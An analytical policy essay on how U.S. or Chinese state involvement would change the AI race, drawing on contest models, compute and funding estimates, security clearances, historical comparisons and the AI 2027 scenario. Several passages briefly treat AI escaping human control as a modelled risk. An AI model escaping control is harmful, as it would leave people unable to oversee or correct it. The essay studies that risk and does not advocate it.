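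With enmity at its maximum of 1, an American lead of 0.5 means a 50 percent chance of disaster. If Beijing's help narrows the lead to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, and the American side still wins. If Washington's help widens the lead to 0.8, the chance falls to 20 percent. In this model, one-sided help changes the risk of disaster well before it changes who wins. While American firms lead, American help lowers the risk, and Chinese help raises it unless it puts China well ahead of them. These results assume that the leader uses its lead to take precautions. A government that stepped in to win as quickly as possible might not let its firms do so.

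*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a "frontrunner" and a "laggard" that each choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence, where an AI built by racing has a 15 percent chance of escaping control. Both are most likely to race when they are level. If the winner takes everything and the more capable side is fairly sure to win, the paper's formulas imply that neither of two equal states would join the other in pausing unless loss of control were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the frontrunner instead has a lead that gives it an 88 percent chance of winning, it would be willing to pause alongside the laggard however little harm loss of control would do, but the laggard would join it only if loss of control were at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. When that ratio is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses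 and the laggard races on. On this account, if China is behind, Chinese government help for its own side makes Washington less willing to pause and Beijing more willing, while American government help for the U.S. side does the opposite.

Heavy state involvement would probably increase secrecy, and formal models differ on whether secrecy makes a race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger is smallest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that cannot see a close rival has less reason to cut corners. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two equal competitors who can each stop for good, and they suggest that the model might also apply to the United States and China. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately that the other has stopped, both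 stop in time. If they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can become an equilibrium. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the first is about knowing how strong a rival is and the second is about knowing whether the rival has stopped, but a secret national project would hide both.

### Copying

In the contest model, each side benefits only from its own work. But the trailing side can also read the leader's papers, hire its staff, steal its models or train on their outputs (distillation). In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through knowledge that spreads from the leader, which closes about a tenth of the gap each month. At the start, when the follower is six months behind, this spread accounts for 81 percent of its progress. As the gap closes, there is less to copy, so the follower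 needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, or 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Gan chose the numbers to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are also illustrative. The results suggest that copying helps a follower stay close more than it helps it get ahead, and that extra compute from the state would matter most to a follower that has nearly caught up.

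Copying also limits how much American subsidies can help. If a fifth of all American effort leaks and counts for the Chinese side as well, the American side's chance in the contest example drops from 75 to 65 percent with no state help. An American subsidy covering half the costs then raises it only to 73 percent, because part of the money pays for research that China gets free. With that much leakage, the American side's chance cannot exceed 83 percent, however much Washington spends. Better security at the laboratories would raise that ceiling.

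### Several firms in each country

Treating each country as one contestant leaves out competition among its own firms. Suppose two American firms with costs of 1 face a single Chinese firm with costs of 3, and each firm wants the prize for itself. Corchón's formula for unequal contestants implies that the Chinese firm would not compete, because it can gain from entering only if its costs are below 2. If a subsidy halved its costs, it would enter and have a 14 percent chance of winning, while each American firm would have 43 percent. The effect on the odds is about as large as before, but here there would be no international race without the subsidy.

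The result changes if firms care only about their country winning. Each firm then has a reason to leave the work to other firms in its country, and if extra effort always costs the same, adding firms does not increase the country's total effort. Real firms mainly want to win for themselves. Yet Chinese laboratories do compete with several American ones, so either their costs are less than three times American costs or they are also working for other rewards, such as customers at home.

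More firms can also make a race more dangerous. In a simple contest between equals, each contestant does less as the number of contestants grows, although their combined effort rises. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a risk of catastrophe that all the laboratories share. With more laboratories, each bears a smaller part of the danger that its own speed creates, so it has a stronger incentive to hurry. A government that merged its laboratories would remove some of this pressure at home, but the foreign rival would remain.

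### Second prizes and separate battles

Coming second in AI may still be worth a great deal, but that need not change the odds. If the loser gets half the value of the prize, only the other half is at stake, so both sides halve their effort and the American side's chance stays at 75 percent. As Corchón notes, p can also be read as the share of the prize that the American side gets. There would then be no single moment of victory, and help from the Chinese government would reduce the American side's share of the world market from 75 to 60 percent.

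The race may also consist of several battles, for example over chips, models and robots. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) studies two contestants with unequal costs who fight several battles at once for a prize that depends on their overall record. A simple calculation shows how having several battles can magnify an advantage. If the American side must win two battles out of three and has a 75 percent chance in each, its overall chance is 84 percent. If Chinese government help lowers its chance in each battle to 60 percent, its overall chance falls to 65 percent, a drop of 19 points instead of the 15 in a single battle. This calculation keeps the odds in each battle fixed, whereas real contestants would shift their effort to the battles they could win.

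### Retaliation, and the time it takes to add effort

When one government helps its firms, the other has a reason to respond. If Beijing halves Chinese firms' costs, Washington can restore its firms' 75 percent chance of winning by halving American costs, which brings total effort to 50. It can also do so by doubling the costs that Chinese firms still bear, for instance by cutting off more chips, which returns total effort to 25. If hindering a rival is cheap, a government can get the same odds that way for much less money than by lowering its own firms' costs.

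Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model both kinds of move together. Each state adds to its own chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers and tries to reduce the other's. The means they list range from diplomacy and economic pressure to cyber operations and drone strikes on data centres. The model diagrams causes and effects without numbers, so it cannot show which state would end up ahead.

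Clancy and Naugle also include delays, whereas the contest model assumes that an extra unit of effort is available at once and costs the same as the one before. A country can create a skilled workforce, but slowly and at high cost. A government that doubles its research budget in a year cannot double the number of experienced researchers that quickly. In the early years of a one-sided programme, a good part of the money might go into higher pay for people already working on AI, so the cost of effective effort would fall by much less than the subsidy.

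## What would change if only the U.S. government took a large role?

In the contest example, a subsidy covering half of the American side's costs raised its chance of winning from 75 to 86 percent. A real programme might achieve less, because leading American firms already raise money on a scale that once required a government. Washington could do more by supplying things that firms cannot simply buy, such as one another's chips, quick permits for power plants and protection from foreign intelligence services. It could also slow the work, above all by excluding many of the researchers.

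### Compute, power and orders

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of what a national project could build. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo programme cost 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho conclude that a project of this size could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. The run would take about 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

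Berg and Ho estimate in two ways how large a training run a U.S. government project could carry out. Three years of spending at Apollo's level would buy enough chips for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The project could instead take over the chips that American companies were already on course to buy, equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100s, and reach about 3 × 10²⁹. The second route needs little extra money, so the gain comes from pooling the companies' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute. Compute for the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would provide a one-time gain of roughly a year's growth.

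A year's worth of compute does not guarantee a year's lead, because developers have to do smaller trial runs before a very large one, and these take time however many chips are available. Chips training one enormous model also cannot serve paying customers. Berg and Ho leave out how the government would get the chips and how its demand would affect prices. They also based their 2027 date on three years of heavy spending from 2025, so a project that began now would finish later, when private firms would have moved closer to the same scale on their own.

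The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City's average of 5.7. Berg and Ho think the government could find it, because power companies already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the Defense Production Act would let the project get priority. Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, also treat power as something firms cannot secure alone. Both worked on AI in the Biden White House. They use an estimate from Anthropic, which Buchanan now advises, that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028. In some months, China has installed more than 90 gigawatts of clean capacity. The American obstacles are mostly procedural, such as environmental assessments that last years and long waits to connect to the grid. Removing them would not require a national project. Buchanan and Collins want companies to pay for the power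 plants and the government to let them build on time.

The best-known official proposal centres on guaranteed orders. In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI supplies to receive a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others. Long contracts give companies a reliable income, so they can invest in advance. This was vital for nuclear weapons and space flight, which at first had no commercial customers, but AI companies already have plenty. The DX rating would probably help more, because it would put the project first in line for chips and turbines, though it would also delay orders from some other American AI companies.

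### Protection from theft

Better security may help the American side as much as government funding would. In the version of the contest example where a fifth of American effort leaks to the Chinese side, stopping the leak would raise the American side's chance of winning from 65 to 75 percent, slightly more than paying half of its costs would.

Nobody knows how much leaks in practice. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for government involvement on security grounds, describes all the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also fears Chinese infiltration, predicted in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress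 would pay for a vast computing cluster. The arrangement might resemble the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing more than outright nationalisation. He argues that no private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage campaign, that no chief executive should command a technology this powerful, and that only a unified effort could give up some of its lead to work on safety.

The risk of espionage is a clearer argument for government protection than for merging the companies into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that Washington could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more attractive target, and spies might target it earlier. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, adds that armies depend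 on electricity, steel and computing, which governments mostly buy from private firms. That comparison is less convincing if a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive, because no country ever gained a decisive advantage from a few months' lead in steel.

### Merging the laboratories

Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and less inventive. Separate laboratories can try different methods, and when one chooses badly, the others carry on. A single project might take much longer to notice a bad choice, because no domestic competitor would be getting better results.

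The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, tries to avoid this problem. Its memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, recommends running several "moonshot" programmes in parallel. One would put a general in charge of a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, where permits are quicker. The memo also proposes a bank to lend to AI infrastructure projects, and it leaves the government to clarify its position on nationalisation. But splitting the effort into parallel projects loses much of the benefit of pooling chips. If the government divided the combined chips equally among four or five programmes, each would have about as much compute as the largest private project has without any merger.

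A federal project would also have to survive changes of government. Buchanan and Collins, former Biden officials who are not neutral about their successors, report that the Biden administration hired hundreds of AI experts and that the next administration fired or lost many of them. Trump's 2025 budget law cut parts of Biden's energy programme, including transmission projects. In the wargames, a new president often dropped the previous strategy. A project that started in 2027 would face a presidential election the following year. Multiyear contracts offer some protection, but a laboratory that relied on federal money would still run a risk that its privately funded rivals mostly avoid.

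### How security clearances could shrink the workforce

A project meant to prevent theft would probably classify its methods and its model weights, the numbers that encode a trained model. Its researchers would then need security clearances, which the United States normally grants only to citizens. Foreigners can sometimes get limited access, but not to top-secret material.

This rule would hit AI research unusually hard. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. Some of them have since become citizens, so the rule would exclude fewer than 70 percent. Those who have not could not qualify quickly. An immigrant usually has to hold a green card for five years before applying for citizenship, and getting the card may take years. China does not recognise dual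 nationality, so a Chinese researcher would also have to give up Chinese citizenship.

Naturalised citizens can apply for a clearance, but investigators look at an applicant's foreign relatives and contacts, so someone with parents in China may wait a long time or be refused. Others would qualify but not want the job. Aschenbrenner expects "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, warn that such measures could deter top talent. A researcher who can earn a fortune at a private company has little reason to accept these conditions, unless the government project has taken that company's chips.

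The contest model gives a rough estimate of how much excluding researchers would lower the American side's chance of winning. Suppose that, with compute fixed, research output rises with the square root of the number of researchers. If the U.S. government pays half the costs and the project loses no researchers, the chance is 86 percent. It falls to 83 percent if the project loses a third of its researchers, and to 77 percent if it loses 70 percent of them, which is barely better than with no federal help. The square root is only a guess, and the chance would fall further if the excluded researchers were better than average or went to work in China.

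In *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, Rehman (2025) proposes enlarging the workforce by giving green cards to every foreign student who earns a doctorate in science or engineering at an accredited American university. But he also wants a "draconian" naturalisation and clearance process for Chinese- and Russian-born AI scientists, even as a condition of staying in the country. That process would keep some of them out of the workforce.

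The government could reduce the damage by classifying only the most sensitive work, letting uncleared researchers do the rest, and speeding up clearance investigations for a small core team. If Aschenbrenner is right that the team would number only a few hundred, officials could consider each case individually. But AI researchers need to share results and try ideas on the best models, so dividing the work by clearance would slow it somewhat.

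### The wartime comparison

The atomic bomb project shows that state funding can be slow to arrive and still be effective. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, and the government formed a committee. The physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter, thought that the government's slowness delayed the project by at least a year. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, after the American committee had ignored a British report for months. Yet the Army tested a bomb in July 1945, less than four years later. Aschenbrenner, who tells much of this story, concedes that a government AI project would probably start just as badly.

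Private companies, including DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler, did much of the work on the Manhattan Project. Ford separately built heavy bombers for the Army Air Forces. A modern project could likewise leave the AI laboratories in private hands. The comparison is weaker on funding. No investor would have paid for a bomb in 1941, so the project depended on federal money. Investors already fund frontier AI, so federal money would partly replace theirs.

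Refugees from Europe were essential at the start. Szilard and Einstein raised the alarm, Fermi led the team that built the first reactor, and the German-born Hans Bethe headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed. Ordinary security rules might have kept some of them out. In 1940, Army investigators advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, but the government did so anyway. Britain barred the refugees Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls from its radar research, so they worked on uranium instead. Their calculations led to the British report that helped persuade Washington to pursue the bomb. Émigrés mattered less in the factories, where the project needed tens of thousands of ordinary workers.

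Letting the refugees in was risky. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came with the British team, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. But Theodore Hall, who was born in New York, did too, so a ban on foreigners would not have stopped all the leaks. Waiving the rules would be harder today. Rehman emphasises that the wartime refugees had fled the enemy and feared its victory, whereas many Chinese researchers in America did not flee China and have relatives there whom Beijing could threaten.

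Rehman also describes the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who served on the U.S. government's Scientific Advisory Board. American officials falsely accused him of espionage and expelled him in 1955. He then founded China's missile and space programmes. His case shows how excluding a researcher can help a rival, although few people are as important to their field as Qian was.

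The race for the atomic bomb during the Second World War was also nearly one-sided, though the Americans didn't know it. They feared Germany would get the bomb first, but the German programme was far from building one. The American lead did not last long, because the Soviet Union, helped by espionage, tested its own bomb in 1949.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In wartime, companies and the government agreed on what the weapons were for, but in February 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over how the department could use Anthropic's Claude models. The department demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said officials had threatened both to use the Defense Production Act to remove the limits and to label the company a supply-chain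 risk. He pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it.

Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. The department applied the label, which the government had previously used only for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

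The dispute concerned how the government may use AI, so it provides little evidence about whether federal help would speed up research. It does show how quickly the government can turn against a laboratory that supplies it. The department could also risk the dispute because it had other suppliers. If the laboratories had merged, the government could not have replaced Anthropic so easily, and Anthropic's researchers could not have worked under different terms elsewhere. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, which suggests that some researchers would leave a project that overrode those limits. Relations later improved enough for Amodei to sign the White House Accord in September.

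Washington can also influence companies without using formal powers. In November, Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him 11 days later. The board said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). A company that must listen to such input is already less independent than its ownership suggests, and the input may serve a president's preferences more than a national strategy.

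### Would Beijing stay out?

Most advocates of a large U.S. government role expect China's government to take a large role too. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes massive Chinese subsidies for chips and AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project counts two Beijing research institutes as national programmes to achieve AGI, which is generous because the institutes have not pooled the country's scarce chips. Aschenbrenner expects a "formidable" Chinese effort. They are therefore proposing a U.S. role in a race that involves both governments, and the gains they promise come as much from keeping up with Beijing as from pulling ahead. Berg and Ho estimate only what the American project could build and do not model a Chinese response.

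Forethought thinks that merging Western projects would prompt China to speed up and to try harder to steal model weights, so it doubts that a merger would do much to help the United States finish first. Its main objection to a merger is that a single project would concentrate too much power at home. Forethought does allow for an important exception, which is that Beijing might want to respond but lack the compute. Then American help would remain one-sided in effect, even if both governments were trying.

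Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project would be dangerous even if its supporters' assumptions are right. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, Beijing would see the project as a threat to its survival. The project would not secure a lead if China could steal the research, and if theft were impossible, China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. Concentrating the project in a few secure places would make such an attack easier. In their illustrative payoffs, a state that races alone gets 2, while each state gets 10 if both hold back.

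They see three ways to avoid this danger and doubt all of them. China might not understand what was at stake, but then, they say, Washington would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its power use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be too close for anyone to take precautions.

Their reply to the first possibility is too quick. American officials could start a project because they wrongly believed that China was racing, or because they feared that it would start later. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and the commission has called for a race anyway. It is therefore quite possible that only Washington would be heavily involved for a time. That period might be short, since a project drawing more power than New York City would be hard to hide from China.

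The evidence that China would use force is weaker. Katzke and Futerman cite the attacks by runners-up in Intelligence Rising, but its players were mostly Western. An attack would risk nuclear retaliation, so theft or a faster Chinese programme seems more likely. China's most damaging response short of attacking America itself might be over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, and Forethought suggests that China might blockade the island to slow American development. A blockade would cut off the American project's supply of new chips when it depended on them most.

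## What would change if only the Chinese government took a large role?

In the contest example, Beijing lowered the American side's chance of winning from 75 to 60 percent by paying half of the Chinese side's costs. It had to pay two-thirds to make the odds even. A real Chinese programme would have much less private money to build on than an American one. The Chinese state also already finances its AI companies and sometimes overrules them.

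### The money to match

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. These figures count financing rounds, such as venture capital, for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. They leave out what established firms spend from their own profits. Alibaba, for example, invested 126 billion yuan (about $18 billion) in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

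The figures also leave out state money, much of which flows through government guidance funds. Central and local governments set these up, often with private partners, to invest in industries the state wants to promote. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the funds put $912 billion into companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. The AI share depends heavily on what counts as an AI company. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* puts it at 23 percent, which would be about $210 billion, spread over 1.4 million "AI-related firms". China's industry ministry counts just over 6,600 AI companies, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), so most of the 1.4 million probably have only a loose connection with AI.

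Other estimates measure different kinds of spending. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) covers guidance funds and research budgets, VoxUkraine's *Control, Innovation, and Billions* reports a Bank of America forecast of all Chinese AI spending, and the consultancy Trivium China (2026) compares data centres.

| Billions of dollars a year | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
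| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | Stanford HAI |
| Guidance funds' investment in AI companies | – | about 16 | Recorded Future |
| Central government spending on AI research (U.S. figure excludes defence) | 2.8 | several (low confidence) | Recorded Future |
| All AI spending, 2025 forecast | – | 84–98, of which 56 public | VoxUkraine |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 (U.S.); planned national data-centre network (China) | 760 | about 60 | Trivium China |

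Adding the guidance funds to China's private investment reduces the ratio of U.S. to Chinese investment from 23 to 1 to about 10 to 1, though some money may be counted twice because the funds include private capital. BOFIT cites a similar estimate from the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did. The true gap is probably closer to tenfold than to 23-fold.

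The Bank of America forecast leaves only $28 billion to $42 billion for everyone except the state. But according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, researchers led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University expected China's technology giants and telecom operators to invest 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) in AI that year. The big telecom operators are state-owned, so the two estimates may differ because they classify public and private investment differently.

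Announced totals can make state spending look larger than it is. Stanford HAI lists a $138 billion state venture capital fund among the events of 2025. This appears to be the fund that Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, describes as having 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) of its own money. The trillion yuan in the headlines is what the government hopes to attract from regions and private investors over the fund's lifetime. Trivium China likewise points out that the 2 trillion yuan for data centres is total investment by everyone involved, which officials had already projected in January 2025.

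Matching the American cloud companies would cost Beijing about $700 billion more a year, or roughly 3.5 percent of China's GDP. A determined government could only just afford that. Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), in *Industrial Policy in China*, put the cost of all Chinese industrial policy at about 4 percent of GDP a year, counting cash, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land. Beijing would have to give AI nearly as much support as it now gives all its favoured industries combined. Export controls and the capacity of its own factories would still limit how many advanced chips it could get, however much it spent.

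### Chips, power and coordination

China could get more out of the chips it already has. Local governments and companies proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and Wang reports that many of the facilities built since the boom began stand idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. A government in full control could assign this capacity to one or two laboratories. Training a frontier model takes many fast chips linked closely in one place, so the government could not combine all of the capacity for that purpose. But it could move ordinary customers onto the scattered older chips and reserve the best ones for training.

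Electricity is China's clearest advantage. CSIS reports that China generated about 250 terawatt-hours more in 2024 than in 2023. That increase averages more than 28 gigawatts, nearly four times what Berg and Ho's American national project would need. China's reserve margin, the spare capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Plentiful power partly makes up for weaker chips, which use more electricity for the same work, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

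The state could also stop companies from duplicating one another's work. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called this a significant waste, particularly of computing power. Yet the same competition cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90 percent, according to Wang. It also gave outsiders a chance. If officials had merged laboratories in 2023, they would probably have chosen Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent to lead, and few would have thought of DeepSeek, which had just grown out of a hedge fund.

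### What state help has achieved so far

The best evidence that the Chinese state can help AI firms comes from facial recognition. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether firms that work for the police become better at making commercial products because they gain access to surveillance video. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms, matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and counted the software each firm registered with the industry ministry. They used a neural network to classify the software as commercial or government.

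Beraja and colleagues compared firms whose first police contract came from a place with many surveillance cameras per person with firms whose first contract came from a place with few. The first group got more data from their police work. Comparing firms with and without contracts would have been misleading, because police forces may choose better firms. Before the contracts, the two groups had been developing at similar rates. Over three years, the firms with more data released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others (95 percent confidence interval about 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20 percent on their level before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products, so the police work didn't crowd out their commercial work.

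This is careful evidence of a moderate effect, but the effect may not extend to frontier models. Police cameras supply the data facial recognition needs, and no private company can collect as much. Language models learn mostly from text, and much of the text on the internet is in English. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) adds that institutional and technical obstacles have kept government agencies from sharing data efficiently with companies in other sectors. Even if state data made the whole Chinese side 20 percent more productive, the American side's chance of winning in the contest example would fall only from 75 to 71 percent.

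State investment funds have a less certain record. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that government funds chose AI firms with weaker early signs of success than private funds did, but that these firms then grew faster. According to SCCEI's summary of the study, their software production had grown 500 percent by 2023, though they still produced less in total than firms with private backing. The growth was large partly because they started from a low level. Among firms with both kinds of investor, 71 percent got government money first, so private investors may see that money as a sign of official support. SCCEI concludes that it is unclear whether the innovation was worth the money.

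The money also doesn't go mainly to the firms that matter most in a race for frontier models. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) found in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that government venture capital is more concentrated in manufacturing than private venture capital. This may be changing. The 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had backed a first group of projects by October 2026, which include model developers, according to Caixin's English headline.

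Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that China's industrial policy as a whole lowers productivity across the economy by about 1.2 percent, because it moves labour and capital to the wrong places. Subsidies tend to cause excess production. But a policy can make a country poorer and still strengthen the industry it favours, because other industries bear the cost. The estimate is therefore a reason to doubt that such policies are good for China, but only a weak reason to doubt that they could help it in an AI race.

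The IMF (2026) finds that state help works better for industries that are already competitive. It associates each additional industrial policy with a 5.6 percent rise, four years later, in a measure of how strongly a country specialises in exporting the targeted product. The rise was 9 percent for products that were already competitive, while other products lost ground at first. If this pattern holds, Chinese subsidies should do more for AI models and robots, which already sell abroad, than for advanced chips, which China needs more.

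Wang argues that wasteful policies can still build a leading industry. About 500 Chinese electric-vehicle ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. The survivors' cars became so cheap that BYD overtook Tesla in 2025 as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. Wang sees the same pattern starting in AI, where some 80,000 Chinese companies have closed in two years. The comparison is persuasive if winning means selling AI to the world, but much less so if it means reaching a capability first, since BYD did not need to invent the electric car before Tesla.

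### How state control could slow the work

Beijing wants Chinese AI to run on Chinese chips. The reported plan for a national network of data centres calls for at least 80 percent of the chips to be domestic, according to Trivium China. This gives Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market and could free China from export controls in the long run. In the meantime, laboratories have to work with weaker chips that are hard to get. In early 2025 only about 40 percent of the AI chips that Huawei manufactured were usable, though that was double the share a year before. Still, Recorded Future cites a Bloomberg report that Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, trained models on domestic chips more cheaply and with similar results. If the domestic-chip requirement reduced the Chinese side's productivity by a third, a subsidy covering half of its costs would lower the American side's chance to 69 percent,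 compared with 60 percent without the requirement.

Political control of products is probably less of a handicap in a race for capability. Recorded Future judges that China's registration and content rules delay AI services for the public but are unlikely to hold back frontier research. A laboratory that kept its best model for itself or the state could avoid most of the delay.

Sudden interventions have probably done more damage. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behaviour, then acted against several other internet companies, including the ride-hailing firm DiDi. The crackdown helped to reduce private funding, as did new financial regulations and American restrictions on investment. By 2024 venture capital fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade and state-owned investors provided 82 percent of the new money, according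 to Wang, so the state was partly replacing private money it had helped to drive away.

State investors also tend to be impatient, even though guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years. Local officials move to new posts every three to five years and want results before they go. They often require a company to put some of the investment back into the local economy. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals let investors demand their money back if a company misses its targets, and in about two-thirds of those cases the founder is personally liable. Such terms suit a company that can open a factory within three years better than one doing research that may lead nowhere. A national project with its own budget could avoid these terms, but putting more money through the existing funds would not.

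In 2026 Beijing also showed that it would block foreign purchases of Chinese AI companies. Butterfly Effect, a developer with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, released the AI agent Manus in March 2025. That summer it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for $2 billion. On 27 April 2026 China's main planning agency banned the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, says this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under security-review rules from 2021.

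The one-sentence order gave no reasons. It referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. The law firm O'Melveny reads this as a sign that Beijing goes by where a firm's technology and founders come from rather than its legal address. By September Manus was independent again, but its future ownership was unsettled, with Tencent under discussion as its largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

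The ban immediately kept a promising product and its developers from an American competitor, but the harm to China will take longer to appear. Founders who cannot sell their companies to foreigners have less to gain from starting them in China, and those who hope to sell may start them elsewhere. Foreign investors also have another reason to stay out. Their share of the value of Chinese venture deals had already fallen from 54.8 percent in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. If the state paid for everything itself, it could replace their money but would still lose their judgement.

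### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month what a one-sided Chinese effort might look like. The leading American laboratory, the fictional OpenBrain, stays private, although it works with the Pentagon. In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, from smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. Its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain.

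China's leader then starts to nationalise AI research. Companies first have to share what they know. Over the following year, the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent, which gets a secure site and a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. At first the group has almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the site. By August 2027 it has almost all of the country's AI compute.

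Centralisation doesn't close the gap. By then, China has 10 percent of the world's compute, while American companies have 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20 percent. Even with nearly every AI chip in China, DeepCent therefore has only about half as much compute as OpenBrain.

In the scenario, therefore, the race stays close because of theft. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that has roughly tripled the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. DeepCent can then use the same model for its own research, but it has fewer chips to run it on, and by the autumn it is about two months behind. By then OpenBrain's newest AI is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so two months of its work is worth more than eight years of human research.

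If OpenBrain had protected its weights, the scenario's Chinese project would have fallen further behind, however well Beijing organised it. China's theft of the weights also draws in the U.S. government, which tightens security at OpenBrain and retaliates with cyberattacks. In one of the two endings, the U.S. government makes OpenBrain's American rivals hand over most of their compute, raising OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent. By then, the one-sided Chinese role has lasted little more than a year.

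All these numbers are the authors' guesses. The scenario's turning point for China has not come on time, as mid-2026 passed without any known nationalisation of AI research. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the new five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

After publishing the scenario, the authors came to expect slower progress, until even the one with the shortest forecast gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. By their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, they had shortened their forecasts and thought such AI would probably arrive in 2027, close to the scenario's own date, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The earlier date leaves Beijing less time to organise a national project, and it gives no reason to think that Beijing will start one.

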